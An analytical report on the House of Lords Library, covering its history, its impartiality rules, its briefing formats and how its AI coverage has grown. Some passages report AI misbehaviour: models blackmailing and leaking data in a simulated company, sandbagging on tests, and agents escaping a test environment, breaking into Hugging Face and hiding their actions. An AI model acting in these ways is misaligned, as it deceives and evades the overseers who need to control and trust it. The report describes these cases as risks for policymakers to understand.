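# The House of Lords Library and its coverage of artificial intelligence

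## Who writes the Library's briefings, for whom, and what does impartiality require?

The House of Lords Library is the research and information service of the UK Parliament's upper chamber. Its staff answer questions from members of the House (called "peers" here, including the bishops) and write briefings to prepare them for upcoming debates and work on bills. Anyone can read the briefings online. Since about 2017, a growing number have covered artificial intelligence (AI).

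The Lords makes laws together with the elected House of Commons, questions ministers and investigates public policy. The party totals in UK Parliament's *Lords membership* show 775 eligible members in June 2026, including 246 Conservatives, 216 Labour peers and 156 crossbenchers, who sit for no party. No group has a majority, so a briefing that favoured one group would serve only a minority of its readers.

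Much of the Library's output relates to one of three kinds of debate. A second reading is the first full debate on the principle of a bill, before peers work through the text in detail at the committee and report stages. In a take-note debate, peers discuss a motion that the House "takes note" of a subject, which commits nobody to action. On 5 June 2026, for example, the House was due to debate a motion from the Archbishop of Canterbury to take note of AI's impact on human relationships and society. A question for short debate is a time-limited debate in which a peer questions the government and a minister replies.

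### From law books to research service

In 1826 a select committee recommended that the House collect English law books for reference, and one of the clerks, John Leary, became the first Librarian. The House was then a court of final appeal as well as a legislature, and the collection mainly supported its judicial work. *History of the House of Lords Library* (Greenhead, 2011) describes how narrow the collection stayed. James Pulman, Librarian from 1861 to 1897, was so reluctant to buy anything except law books and parliamentary papers that he had to be ordered in 1875 to resume buying works of history. Edmund Gosse, the literary critic who held the post from 1904 to 1914, broadened the collection with English and French literature and the classics, but peers still had no research staff.

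The pressure for a research service came from life peers, who hold their seats for life and cannot pass them on. They first sat in 1958 and asked more of the Library than its earlier users had. In 1976, when the Library had ten staff, the Leader of the House appointed a working group from all sides of the chamber, led by Lord Eccles, a former minister. Its report of March 1977 recommended a proper research service, more books on current affairs, an enquiry centre and professionally qualified librarians. Greenhead credits the report with effectively creating the present service. Roger Morgan, who became Librarian later that year, carried out its recommendations and hired the first research clerks. By 2011 the Library had well over thirty staff. The Library's long connection with the judges had ended in 2009, when the Law Lords left for the new Supreme Court and took their own library with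 them.

### The researchers and their readers

By 2017 the Library employed around 45 people, most of them librarians or researchers. Purvis (2017), who led the researchers, described them in *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library* as generalists who could find sources, sift large volumes of evidence and write a balanced briefing to a strict deadline. He set the standards and had overall editorial control of what they produced. Because of the deadlines, the team relied increasingly on blogs and specialist contacts in universities, as well as on academic journals.

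The Library's research team is small, though it has grown. Patrick Vollmer, the Lords librarian, was one of four researchers when he joined in 2002. The team had 14 by the time he gave an interview, *An open book*, to *The House*, a magazine about Parliament. The interview is undated, but the figure is from about spring 2023. The interviewer asked about a coming summer in which the Levelling Up, Online Safety and retained EU law bills might all need the Library's help, and all three became law in 2023.

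The Library was already writing briefings in advance by July 2011, when it published Greenhead's history as number 24 in that year's series. The magazine credits Vollmer with introducing them after he became head of research in 2013, but the change then was probably one of scale. Vollmer says the briefings dealt with many of the routine questions, and the enquiries that remained became more technical.

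The word "generalist" also needs qualification, because some researchers have a main subject but write about others too. A job advert that closed in October 2025, Diversity Jobs Group's *Researcher (Economics)*, sought someone with a degree in economics or a related subject to be the Library's principal researcher on the economy, tax, banking and trade. The same person would write briefings "in all areas of policy", take enquiries by phone and email, and staff the research desk.

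The House of Lords Library writes its briefings for peers and their personal staff, so a briefing on AI is meant for someone who may have to speak on the subject that week. The Library commits to briefing them on every major item of business in the House. It also publishes briefings on topical subjects and answers thousands of individual enquiries a year. Members of the public may read the briefings and reuse them under an open licence, but the authors cannot advise them, and a separate enquiry service handles public questions about the House.

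### What impartiality permits

In its disclaimer, the House of Lords Library promises peers "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information" in support of their parliamentary duties. It adds that briefings give general information and are no substitute for specific advice. The Library makes every effort to ensure that a briefing is correct on the day of publication, but does not commit to updating it afterwards. AI changes quickly, so readers need to check a briefing's date first.

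The fullest account of how researchers stay impartial is the House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), to which Nicky Newson of the Lords Library contributed. It draws on practice at Westminster to advise officials in other parliaments, so it indicates how the Lords Library works but does not set its rules. It says authors should set out at least the views of the government and the leading opposition parties, and consider adding those of pressure groups, academics and businesses. They should cite their sources, separate fact from opinion where they can, and choose unemotive words. If little evidence supports a policy, the author may write that "there is evidence to suggest that the proposal will not work", but not that the proposal is unjustified.

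A briefing can be balanced in this sense and still give some views less space than others. On climate change, the handbook's example, a briefing should acknowledge the view of the small number of politicians who reject the scientific evidence, but not give it undue prominence. Authors may point out that a government statement is inconsistent or that one study contradicts all the others, and they may draw conclusions where strong evidence supports them. On controversial questions they should be more careful and, if in doubt, present the evidence and let parliamentarians decide. The handbook says that complete impartiality in the eyes of every reader is probably impossible, and someone still has to choose what to include. As of 2017, every briefing the Lords Library published had to pass an editorial review that considered impartiality.

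The article that the House of Lords Library (2026) published for the Archbishop's debate applies this method to AI. It quotes Kim Malfacini of OpenAI on the theory that people whose needs are increasingly met by AI companions learn to meet one another's needs less, then gives the opposing argument that designers could build companions that improve people's social skills. On copyright, it presents both the creative industries' argument that training AI on protected works is infringement and the government's description of the law as uncertain. The article's only judgement of its own is that evidence about the effect of AI companions on relationships is limited, and it makes no recommendations. Library authors may report that a committee, a charity or a company wants the government to ban something, but they may not call for the ban themselves.

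The handbook sets looser rules for confidential work, which includes bespoke enquiries, questions from single peers that the Library answers individually. A researcher may supply arguments for only one side if the parliamentarian wants that. The answer should still rest on facts or clearly attributed sources, and it should state the question the parliamentarian asked. Library staff can therefore help a peer prepare a one-sided speech without breaking the rules.

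### Select committees, the Commons Library and POST

Other parliamentary publications are easily mistaken for the Library's. The Copyright Agency's *House of Lords report warns of dangers of unpaid use of content* (2026) is about a report by the Communications and Digital Committee, a Lords select committee. Select committees are groups of peers who hold inquiries, question witnesses and agree reports, and their job includes making recommendations. The committee wanted the government to rule out a new copyright exception that would let companies mine works for commercial purposes unless the owners opted out. It also wanted a legal duty of transparency about AI training data. The Library's article for the June debate leaves out these recommendations and cites the report only to explain how developers train generative AI and where the law is in dispute.

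House of Lords committees heard from 700 witnesses and published 41 reports in the 2024-25 financial year, according to WiredGov's *Review of House of Lords committee activity 2024-25* (2025). UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* summarises an earlier report, published in December 2023, on AI in weapon systems. That report concluded that the government must seek public confidence and democratic endorsement for its development and use of AI. Officials help to draft committee reports, but they follow different instructions from those given to Library authors. The House of Commons Library handbook treats committee reports as political documents, and tells staff to help the committee present its views effectively even if those views appear to contradict the evidence.

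The House of Commons Library does roughly the same job for MPs as the Lords Library does for peers, but with many more staff. Fraser, in *House of Commons librarian interview*, an undated article apparently from the early 2020s, put the number at around 220, including 80 expert researchers. The two libraries also treat old briefings differently. Under the Commons Library's *Editorial policy*, authors frequently update their papers, and the date on a paper is the date of its last significant change.

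The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is part of the Commons Library but works for both Houses, mainly for their select committees. It specialises in research evidence and in spotting scientific developments early. Its authors often interview people in universities, industry and government, and outside experts may review a draft before publication. POST's *Editorial policy* is closer to the Lords Library's on revision, as the office does not normally update its publications. Lords researchers use its work, and the June 2026 article refers peers to a POST briefing on AI in education.

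### AI in the Library's own work

Vollmer was sceptical about chatbots in 2023. A colleague had asked one who the Lords librarian was, and it named a former colleague who had never had any connection with the Library. Vollmer told The House that somebody would still have to understand what a peer was asking. He doubted that algorithms would ever pick up the nuance, but said he might be "completely wrong". The story dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Library staff were at least trying the tools. *ChatGPT and parliamentary work* (James, 2024) lists a Library overview of ChatGPT that combined case studies with the author's own experience of using it.

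AI has since become ordinary office software at Westminster. In *House of Commons*, a written answer about officials' use of AI, Smith (2025) stated that all officials and parliamentary account holders had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and that there were no records of how they used it. In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, Davies (2026), Clerk Assistant of the Commons, reported that all staff groups had guidance on generative AI. The Commons Library had added guidance for its own researchers, including on prompts, and was testing how AI could help with papers without introducing bias or errors. The Lords Committee Office was trying out AI summaries of evidence. Davies also described a problem specific to parliaments. Copilot's safety filters block some political content, and had stopped an MP from writing a newsletter. Her paper does not mention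 the Lords Library.

The Commons Library and POST include the same AI statement in their published editorial policies. According to the statement, people research, draft and review all of their work. Staff sometimes use AI to help find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility, but human authors and editors decide what to include, and the two bodies accept full responsibility for everything they publish. The statement rules out AI as an author but does not promise to label briefings that AI helped to word, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI was used in the wording of a particular briefing.

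The Lords Library appears to have no equivalent. Neither its disclaimer nor its description of its services mentioned AI in June 2026, and searches found no separate statement. If Smith's answer covers all account holders, the Library's researchers have Copilot Chat, and the general staff guidance presumably applies to them. The Library has apparently not explained in public whether they use AI in writing briefings, or within what limits.

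## How does a research briefing differ from an In Focus article?

The House of Lords Library publishes most of its research as research briefings and In Focus articles. Its *How to search our research* defines research briefings as "longer, PDF-based analysis" of bills, debates and topical affairs, and In Focus articles as "shorter, web-based articles" on topical issues, current affairs and the business of the House. The Library also publishes the Current Affairs Digest, a monthly round-up of articles from the specialised press, blogs and journals.

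In practice, the two main formats now differ mainly in subject. In 2026 the Library publishes research briefings on bills and In Focus articles on debates, committee reports and topical issues. The definitions above distinguish the formats mainly by length and medium, since both can cover business in the House and topical matters.

The House of Lords Library uses the word "briefing" for both research briefings and In Focus articles. It says that it publishes "research briefings on every major item of business", but much of that business gets an In Focus article. Many In Focus summaries also call the article "this briefing". Readers can tell the two types apart by the label above the title, or filter a search by publication type. The filter is not available in a joint search of the Lords Library, the Commons Library and POST.

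### Which business gets which format

The House of Lords Library lists 12 research briefings from 2026, all on bills. They include briefings on the government's Railways Bill and a Liberal Democrat peer's bill on burial space. The burial bill is a private member's bill, meaning that a member who is not a minister introduced it. Of 13 In Focus articles that the Library lists from the same year, none is on a bill before the House. The closest is about a defence readiness bill that ministers had said they would introduce later.

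UK Parliament's *House of Lords*, a feed of new Library publications, has 61 entries from 6 October to 3 December 2026, two of them repeats. Fourteen have a number with the prefix LLN, and all 14 are about bills. The other 45 have no such number. Most of these are presumably In Focus articles, but two are data dashboards about the House. Judging by their titles, nine of the 45 are about committee reports, and many of the rest are about policy subjects such as dementia care, undersea cables and tourist taxes. Only one names a bill in its title, and it is about a committee's special report on that bill.

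The division was less strict in the past. The House of Lords Library's *Research Briefing* lists 15 titles from July and early August 2024, and only four are on bills. Ten prepared peers for debates on the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for a new session, and one listed past Leaders of the House. Another research briefing gives the length of every prorogation (the formal end of a session) since 1900. An In Focus article from about 2022 was an exception in the other direction, covering a private member's bill on motor insurance. These shorter articles may also cover regulations that ministers make under existing acts, as one on draft chemicals regulations did in 2026.

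The LLN prefix dates from when the Library called its longer papers Library Notes. The latest number in the feed is LLN-2026-0064, for a briefing of 3 December 2026 on a disability benefits bill. This suggests that the Library had produced about 64 research briefings that year by then, if the numbers started at 1 in January and the Library skipped none. The feed has no gaps between 51 and 64, which supports the second assumption.

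The Library published numbered papers about twice as fast in 2018 as in 2026. European Sources Online, a catalogue of publications on Europe, dates number 107 to 24 October 2018, whereas number 55 came out on 22 October 2026. Number 107 covered the case for a referendum on the Brexit negotiations, and number 98 covered Brexit's impact on the Good Friday Agreement. Papers like these would probably be In Focus articles now, which may explain much of the fall in numbered papers.

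Research briefings do not seem to come out any earlier than In Focus articles, although few of the dates are known. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* dates the Library's briefing on that bill to 18 March 2024, four days before the second reading on 22 March. The King's Speech briefings of 2024 appeared five or six days before the speech. An In Focus article on AI for a debate in July 2023 appeared six days ahead. The January 2026 article on AI and human control appeared at most 17 days ahead, because its author consulted one source on 22 December and the debate was on 8 January. A peer who relies on either format may have less than a week to read it and write a speech.

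### An AI bill in the longer format

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. The text in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* has nine clauses. Clause 1 would require the secretary of state to make regulations creating a new body, the AI Authority. The next five cover:

- principles for regulating AI
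- regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision
- AI responsible officers
- transparency, intellectual property and labelling
- public engagement

The last three contain definitions and other technical provisions. Anyone briefing on a bill has to work from someone else's text and cannot easily leave out the dull or awkward parts.

A bill also comes with parliamentary papers that an author can use. Under clause 1, ministers would set up the authority through regulations, so much of the detail would come later. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, reported on the bill in December 2023, three months before the Library's briefing.

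Early in the briefing, the Library told peers that the bill would be "a departure from the UK government's current approach to the regulation of AI". The sentence does not say whether the change would be a good one. An opponent could have used it as a warning, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who thought the government's approach timid, took it as a point in the bill's favour, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* records.

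The summaries of later bill briefings show how the Library explains a change in the law. For a 2026 bill on lobbying, the Library names the 2014 act that set up the register of lobbyists, points out that people who lobby for their own employer are exempt, and says that the bill would extend the register to them. For the Armed Forces Bill, it separates the main legal effect, renewing a 2006 act for five years, from the wider benefits that the government expects. Summaries can also include party reactions. In the summary of the motor insurance article, the Library notes that the government had supported the bill in the Commons and that Labour had not opposed it.

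The House of Lords Library has prepared at least one other research briefing on AI, for the December 2024 second reading of Lord Clement-Jones's own bill on automated decisions by public authorities. Both briefings covered private members' bills. The government had promised AI legislation, but by June 2026 it had chosen a more targeted approach. Unless ministers change their minds, individual peers will mostly determine whether the Library writes more of these longer briefings on AI.

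### A question about human control in the shorter format

In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, also a Conservative, had a question for short debate on what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". He referred to a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight. There was no bill to work through clause by clause, so the House of Lords Library author had to decide what to cover and in what order. The In Focus article has 44 numbered references and an estimated reading time of 15 minutes.

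It first defines AI and autonomous systems, then explains two ways in which people could lose control. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI properly. The systems may be too complex or fast to follow, people may trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. In active loss of control, the AI itself undermines supervision. Someone may have designed it to do so, or it may be misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with human intentions. The author cites an experiment in a simulated company, in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

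The author next discussed likelihood, writing that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

The section on UK policy explains that the country has no AI-specific law and relies on existing law and non-statutory principles. It describes the government's AI Security Institute, where one team tests ways of stopping AI from undermining human control and another funds research into making AI do what people intend. It then follows the promised legislation from Labour's 2024 manifesto to December 2025, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas instead of one "big all-encompassing bill". The article ends with recommendations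 from outside organisations and a short reading list.

The author relied heavily on a few sources. Ten of the 18 notes in the background section cite the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 18 of the 21 notes in the policy section cite the UK government or Parliament. These sources are reasonable for the purpose, but a peer who wanted a second opinion on how control might fail would have to look elsewhere.

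### When an In Focus article is long

In Focus articles can be long. The House of Lords Library's article for a take-note debate on 24 July 2023 has about 65,200 characters of text on its web page, three times as many as the January 2026 article, which has about 21,700 including notes. At the same reading speed, the older article would take around 45 minutes to read.

The briefing is probably long because the motion was broad. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher, asked the House to take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks, and possible approaches to regulation in the UK and abroad. The briefing defines the main types of AI and includes ChatGPT's definitions for comparison, with a warning that such systems sometimes make things up. Charts from a government study of 3,170 UK companies show the industry's size and location. On jobs, the briefing compares a 2021 forecast by the consultancy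 PwC, in which lower-paid clerical and process work was most at risk, with a 2023 analysis by OpenAI, which found higher-paid occupations more exposed to language models.

The January 2026 article could be brief partly because it refers peers to this earlier one, then two and a half years old, for details of AI's general risks.

### Balance in practice

The four organisations in the recommendations section of the January 2026 article all want stronger safeguards:

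- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wants a law that requires testing before release and lets regulators intervene.
- ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at every mental task.
- RAND, a US research organisation working for the UK government on this subject, recommends clear criteria for detecting loss of control and plans for containing it.
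- The Centre for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, would make cloud computing companies liable for AI that escapes human control on their hardware.

The section includes no views from AI developers, or from anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated or that such measures would cost too much.

In the text, the author says only that there is debate about whether superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. Reference 17 cites an article for each side. One, by Andrea Miotti in *Time*, is also the author's source for ControlAI's proposed ban. The other, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas in *The Economist*, has a headline calling such fears "overdone". A peer who skips the notes will therefore learn why ControlAI wants a ban but not why other experts think the fear is misplaced.

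The article is not alarmist. It says several times that the risk is uncertain, and it quotes the head of MI5 on the danger of "hype and scaremongering", but it does not give the argument that the risk is small. Although the Commons Library's handbook asks for the opposition's views, the article reports only what the Conservatives did about AI safety in office, not what they wanted in opposition by the end of 2025. It does not favour Labour ministers either, as it states plainly that they had not published the legislation they promised.

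The House of Lords Library's summary of a June 2026 article on AI regulation is more balanced. In one sentence, it reports that supporters argue a law covering all sectors is necessary to deal with a broad range of risks, and that critics claim it could stifle innovation. Using "argue" for supporters and "claim" for critics could still be read as slightly favouring the supporters.

The wording of the two questions explains part of the difference. The House of Lords Library's *AI regulation in the UK* was for a debate in which, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Lord Holmes asked the government for its assessment of "the case for a cross-sector AI regulation bill". Assessing the case for a bill naturally involves considering the case against it. Lord Fairfax's question took for granted that AI should stay under control and asked what ministers were doing about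 it, so a list of further measures was a natural answer. Organisations that publish proposals on loss of control also tend to be worried about it, so the author may have found few sceptical proposals to include.

A motion's wording does not fully determine what the Library's article covers, however. Lord Ravensdale's motion in 2023 mentioned risks and not benefits, yet the Library's article covered both. It gave the European Parliament's list of AI's benefits to society before a list of 15 risks by the futurist Bernard Marr. That article had more room, but the January 2026 article already cited a sceptical source in its notes, and a sentence or two on that source's argument would have fitted easily into a 15-minute read.

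## How has its AI coverage grown since 2017, and what does it leave out?

Since 2017 the House of Lords Library has published at least 15 research briefings and In Focus articles with AI or an AI technique in the title. The earliest known one dates from May 2022. Where the Library's lists give no date, the table shows a period estimated from the item's place in the list or the date of the debate.

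| Date | Title | Format | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2022 | Artificial intelligence policy in the UK: Liaison Committee report | Probably In Focus | Debate on the report, 25 May 2022 |
| 18 July 2023 | Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation | In Focus | Take-note debate, 24 July 2023 |
| 20 November 2023 | Educational technology: Digital innovation and AI in schools | In Focus | A forthcoming Lords debate |
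| 18 March 2024 | Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | Research briefing | Second reading, 22 March 2024 |
| Spring 2024 | AI in Weapon Systems Committee report: Proceed with caution | In Focus | Committee report |
| Late 2024 | Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill | Research briefing | Second reading, 13 December 2024 |
| January to March 2025 | Copyright and artificial intelligence: Impact on creative industries | In Focus | Not stated in summary |
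| Mid-2025 | AI and creative technology scaleups: Communications and Digital Committee report | In Focus | Committee report |
| December 2025 | AI in the NHS | In Focus | Not stated in summary |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems | In Focus | Question for short debate, 8 January 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Superintelligent AI: Should its development be stopped? | In Focus | Not stated in summary |
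| By 4 June 2026 | AI regulation in the UK: Debate on the need for cross-sector legislation | In Focus | Lord Holmes's question, 4 June 2026 |
| By 5 June 2026 | Artificial intelligence: Impact on human relationships and society | In Focus | Take-note debate, 5 June 2026 |
| July to October 2026 | Screen use, artificial intelligence and social media: Impact on children and young people | In Focus | Not stated in summary |
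| 27 October 2026 | Is AI weakening the value of a university degree? | In Focus | None named |

### How complete the list is

Most of these titles come from the Library's own lists of research on science, technology and the environment. The lists used for the table cover March to October 2019, the winter of 2020–21 and most of the time since October 2023. Other sources filled some gaps. A catalogue entry dates the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK* to 2022, and a later notice confirms that the Library produced it. Dune's *AI in the NHS*, a company blog post, dates the Library's article of the same name to December 2025. The table could still be missing AI publications, especially from 2017, 2018, 2020 and spring 2021 to autumn 2023.

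The Library's AI coverage may also include a short briefing from 2017. It concerns a debate on 12 October that year, in which Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, asked the House to take note of how globalisation, technology and demographic change were affecting the future of work. The Future of Work Hub, a website about employment, carries the briefing's introduction but does not name the author. The Library probably wrote the briefing, as it regularly prepares such papers. The introduction mentions new technology but not AI, and the briefing is not in the table.

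With so many gaps in the available lists, yearly totals cannot show how fast AI coverage grew, but two periods of about six months allow a rough comparison. The House of Lords Library's *Science & Environment* lists 30 publications from 25 March to 3 October 2019. The Library labelled 11 of them as science and technology, and none of the 30 has AI in its title. In early December 2026, the Library's newest science and technology page showed 15 publications going back to about the start of June, and four had AI in the title.

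Counting titles also misses AI inside wider briefings. Of the 15 items that the House of Lords Library listed between 12 October 2023 and 9 February 2024, four cover AI, but only the one on schools has it in the title. The other three discuss AI in their summaries: a briefing on science in the King's Speech and two issues of the Current Affairs Digest, one on medical scans and one on drug discovery. The title count also leaves out a 2024 article on surveillance technology at protests, whose summary discusses live facial recognition.

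### Why coverage grew

Coverage has probably grown mainly because peers have brought more AI business to the House. The reason for publication is known for ten of the 15 publications: five prepared peers for motions or questions, three dealt with committee reports and two dealt with bills.

The Library briefed peers on the first version of Lord Holmes's AI bill before its second reading in March 2024. That version reached third reading on 10 May 2024 but did not become law. Lord Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, shows no activity after that day. The Library's lists from 2025 include no new briefing on the bill, although AI was hardly a less important subject than a year before. The simpler explanation is that there was no debate, though the earlier briefing may also have made another seem unnecessary.

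A few peers account for much of this business. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the Lords select committee on AI and opened the debate on its report on 19 November 2018 (Hansard, 2018). On 12 February 2020, he asked a question for short debate about the use of algorithms to make decisions and predictions in the public sector (Hansard, 2020). His 2024 bill, which led to a research briefing, was on the same subject. The 2022 article also stems from his committee's work, because the Liaison Committee was checking what the government had done since the 2018 report.

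Lord Holmes prompted two of the publications in the table, the briefing on his bill and the article for his question in June 2026. He also sits on the Communications and Digital Committee, according to a fellow member, Lord McNally, in the June debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament. The committee's report on start-ups led to an article in 2025. Committee work therefore tends to produce Library publications twice, once when the House considers the report and again when committee members pursue the subject themselves.

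Some parliamentary business on AI seems to have had no Library article. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records a debate on 21 November 2024 about the committee's report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Library's list from around that date includes nothing on it, but these lists can miss titles. The one for spring 2024, for example, omits the Library's briefing on Lord Holmes's bill. It is also unclear whether the Library prepared anything for Lord Clement-Jones's debates in 2018 and 2020, though it probably did for at least one. In 2019 it produced reading packs for several questions for short debate and for a committee report on regulating the digital world.

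Peers' business does not explain all of the House of Lords Library's AI coverage. The Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) cites no debate, bill or committee report as the reason it was written, and seems to be a topical article that the Library chose to write. Authors may also have become more willing to put AI in a title. For example, the title of the article on children mentions AI, screens and social media, and a similar article in 2019 might have mentioned only the last two.

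### From national strategy to companionship

The May 2022 article was about national strategy. The government wanted the UK to be an "AI superpower", and the Liaison Committee had examined how well the government was carrying out its AI policy. The July 2023 article, published after the release of ChatGPT, covered almost the whole subject, from the size of the industry to regulation abroad.

That article listed 15 risks, with "loss of human connection" twelfth and existential risk last. The Library later covered both in separate articles. The Archbishop of Canterbury's debate in June 2026 led to an article on AI and human relationships, and two articles from the winter of 2025–26 dealt with autonomous systems and superintelligence. In the second, the Library asked whether developers should stop trying to build superintelligent AI. Its summary reports a claim that such AI might be possible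 "in a few thousand days", and adds that others are more sceptical.

In between, the subjects were more practical. In 2024 the Library covered regulation, weapons and automated decisions by public authorities. In 2025 it covered copyright, British start-ups that are sold or move abroad, and the health service. The order partly reflects how people use the technology. Companionship could hardly have been a major subject before chatbots were common. By 2025, just over half of people over 16 in the UK used generative AI. Of those users, 12% treated it as a friend or someone to talk to, according to the Ofcom survey cited in the Library's June 2026 article.

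The Library wrote about jobs throughout, but the evidence changed. The House of Lords Library (2023) relied on forecasts, including PwC's estimate that about 7% of UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% within 20. By June 2026 there was some evidence that employment had actually fallen in some jobs exposed to AI, such as computer programming, but also in hospitality, where AI matters much less. The article on degrees similarly cites studies that attribute the general decline in UK graduate roles mainly to the wider economy and post-pandemic adjustments.

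The Library's coverage of education moved in the same direction. The summary of the 2023 article on schools refers to the opportunities and risks of a technology whose use was likely to increase. The October 2026 article cites a survey in which 95% of students used AI in their studies, 94% had used it to help with assessed work and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into that work. It also reports that some universities are returning to handwritten and oral exams, and that AI tutors deliver most of the teaching on master's programmes at one London institution.

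### Subjects that peers do not raise

Because peers largely set the agenda, the Library can miss an important subject for months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped their testing environment during an internal test at OpenAI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published on 12 October, explains that they went online, broke into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they were doing. The UK government announced a new capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents.

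By early December 2026, the House of Lords Library's science and technology list had no title or summary about the break-in. Its *Science and the environment by topic* had none either on 4 December, when its newest science and technology articles were about pancreatic cancer, soil and forensic science. In roughly the previous 13 months, the Library had published articles on litter on canal towpaths and the flour milling industry. Those articles may well have been useful to the peers who wanted them, but the choice of subjects is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

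The Library's coverage of AI misuse is also limited. Rough explains that AI could make cyberattacks quicker and easier to stage at scale, and could help people develop biological weapons. None of the 15 titles in the table is specifically about either danger, though the Library's briefings on cyber security may cover AI's role in cyberattacks.

Most of these omissions are reasonable, because the Library's main job is to prepare peers for business in the House, and a small research team could not follow every development in AI. Leaving out the break-in is harder to justify, because the Library's remit also includes topical subjects and it appears to have published the article on degrees without a debate to prompt it. It could have published an equally short article on the break-in, with an estimated reading time of five minutes.

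### Technical explanation and judgement

The Commons briefing is an overview of AI safety that starts from the subject rather than from a motion. Rough defines AI safety and distinguishes two approaches. The technical approach tries to make systems reliable, secure and likely to behave as instructed, often by testing them before release. The sociotechnical approach also examines the social, political and cultural setting in which people build and use them. She then covers risks ranging from biased training data to deliberate misuse. None of the 15 Lords titles covers AI safety as a whole, so a peer would have to piece together the same overview from several articles.

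However, the House of Lords Library's January 2026 article covers loss of control in more detail than the web summary that accompanies the Commons briefing's longer PDF. The Library explains goal misspecification, in which the objectives developers set lead a system to pursue unintended goals, and sandbagging, in which a system underperforms on tests to hide what it can do. It also describes a safeguard in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour for people to check.

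The article does not explain how developers train a model, or why training might produce a goal that nobody wanted. It says little about alignment research except that methods should reward desired behaviour and work with little or no human oversight. A peer will learn that misalignment can happen without learning why it is hard to prevent. For basic definitions, the article cites the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an explainer written for both Houses. It is sensible for a team of generalists to leave the basics to a specialist office, but the explainer was already two years old when the article appeared.

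Neither library tells parliamentarians which experts are right about AI. Rough reports disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Readers who want a verdict are therefore objecting to parliamentary research in general, not to the Lords Library in particular. The Lords Library's impartiality rules do leave some room for conclusions where the evidence is strong. For example, the article on degrees concludes that AI's effects on graduate jobs "may be more nuanced" than some commentators suggest. There is much less data on loss of control, and the Library's coverage of it mostly reports what others believe.

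### Statements that go out of date

The January 2026 article relies on the July 2023 one for AI's general risks, but the older article was out of date by June 2026. It still referred to Google Bard, a chatbot Google renamed Gemini in 2024, and described the 2024 US presidential election as a future event that AI might affect. Its figures for the British AI industry were from 2022. Much of its explanation of the risks is still useful, but a peer who relied on it for the state of the technology would be about three years behind.

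A more serious problem is that on 7 July 2026 the January article still said that experts "agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control". Its sources for that sentence were from January and October 2025, so they were between two and 12 months old when the article appeared. In early December 2026 the article's summary in the Library's list of In Focus articles had not changed since the start of the year and still referred only to "future" systems that might evade human control. The Library may have revised the full text after July, but the unchanged summary suggests that it did not. Its lists also show no new article on loss of control.

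The agents in the break-in escaped an environment meant to contain them and tried to hide it, so evading oversight is no longer only a future possibility, and a peer who reads the article now needs to know that. The original sentence may still be right in one sense, because nobody permanently lost control of the agents and the experts may have meant something closer to that.

The summary's statement that the UK "currently lacks AI-specific regulations or legislation" also needs qualifying. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by October. The article's account of government policy predates Andy Burnham replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister.

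The Library promises only that a briefing is correct on the day of publication, and revising old articles would take researchers away from new ones. When a subject returns to the House often, a new article can update readers instead, as the June 2026 article on regulation did. These reasons do not fully justify the reference to the 2023 article, which was already old when the author chose it, although the reference gives the date, so an attentive reader has some warning. Adding a short note about the summer's events to the top of the January article would also take much less work than a full revision.

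Peers can also get newer information by putting their own questions to the Library, and some may have asked about the break-in and received a detailed answer. The public cannot use this service or see its answers, so the published record probably understates what the Library knows about AI and has told peers. For the public, the January article is still the Library's main account of how people might lose control of AI.

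## How widely is it read, and how often do peers cite it?

Most peers use the House of Lords Library. According to Purvis, 734 members used at least one of its services in the year before March 2017. *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of eligible members at 802 in April 2017, so roughly nine in ten used the Library. The share is approximate because the membership changes during a year. It also doesn't distinguish peers who borrowed one book from those who asked for help before every speech.

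The regular users are a smaller group. Vollmer told The House that their number roughly matched the average daily attendance. Some came to the Library before every debate they were going to speak in. Others came with a first question about a policy and kept coming back.

### Enquiries, copies and hits

In the year to March 2017, the Library produced over 300 briefings and distributed 28,547 items. If those items were all copies of the briefings, each briefing had at most about 95 copies on average. Nearly 600 people across Parliament subscribed to the Current Affairs Digest.

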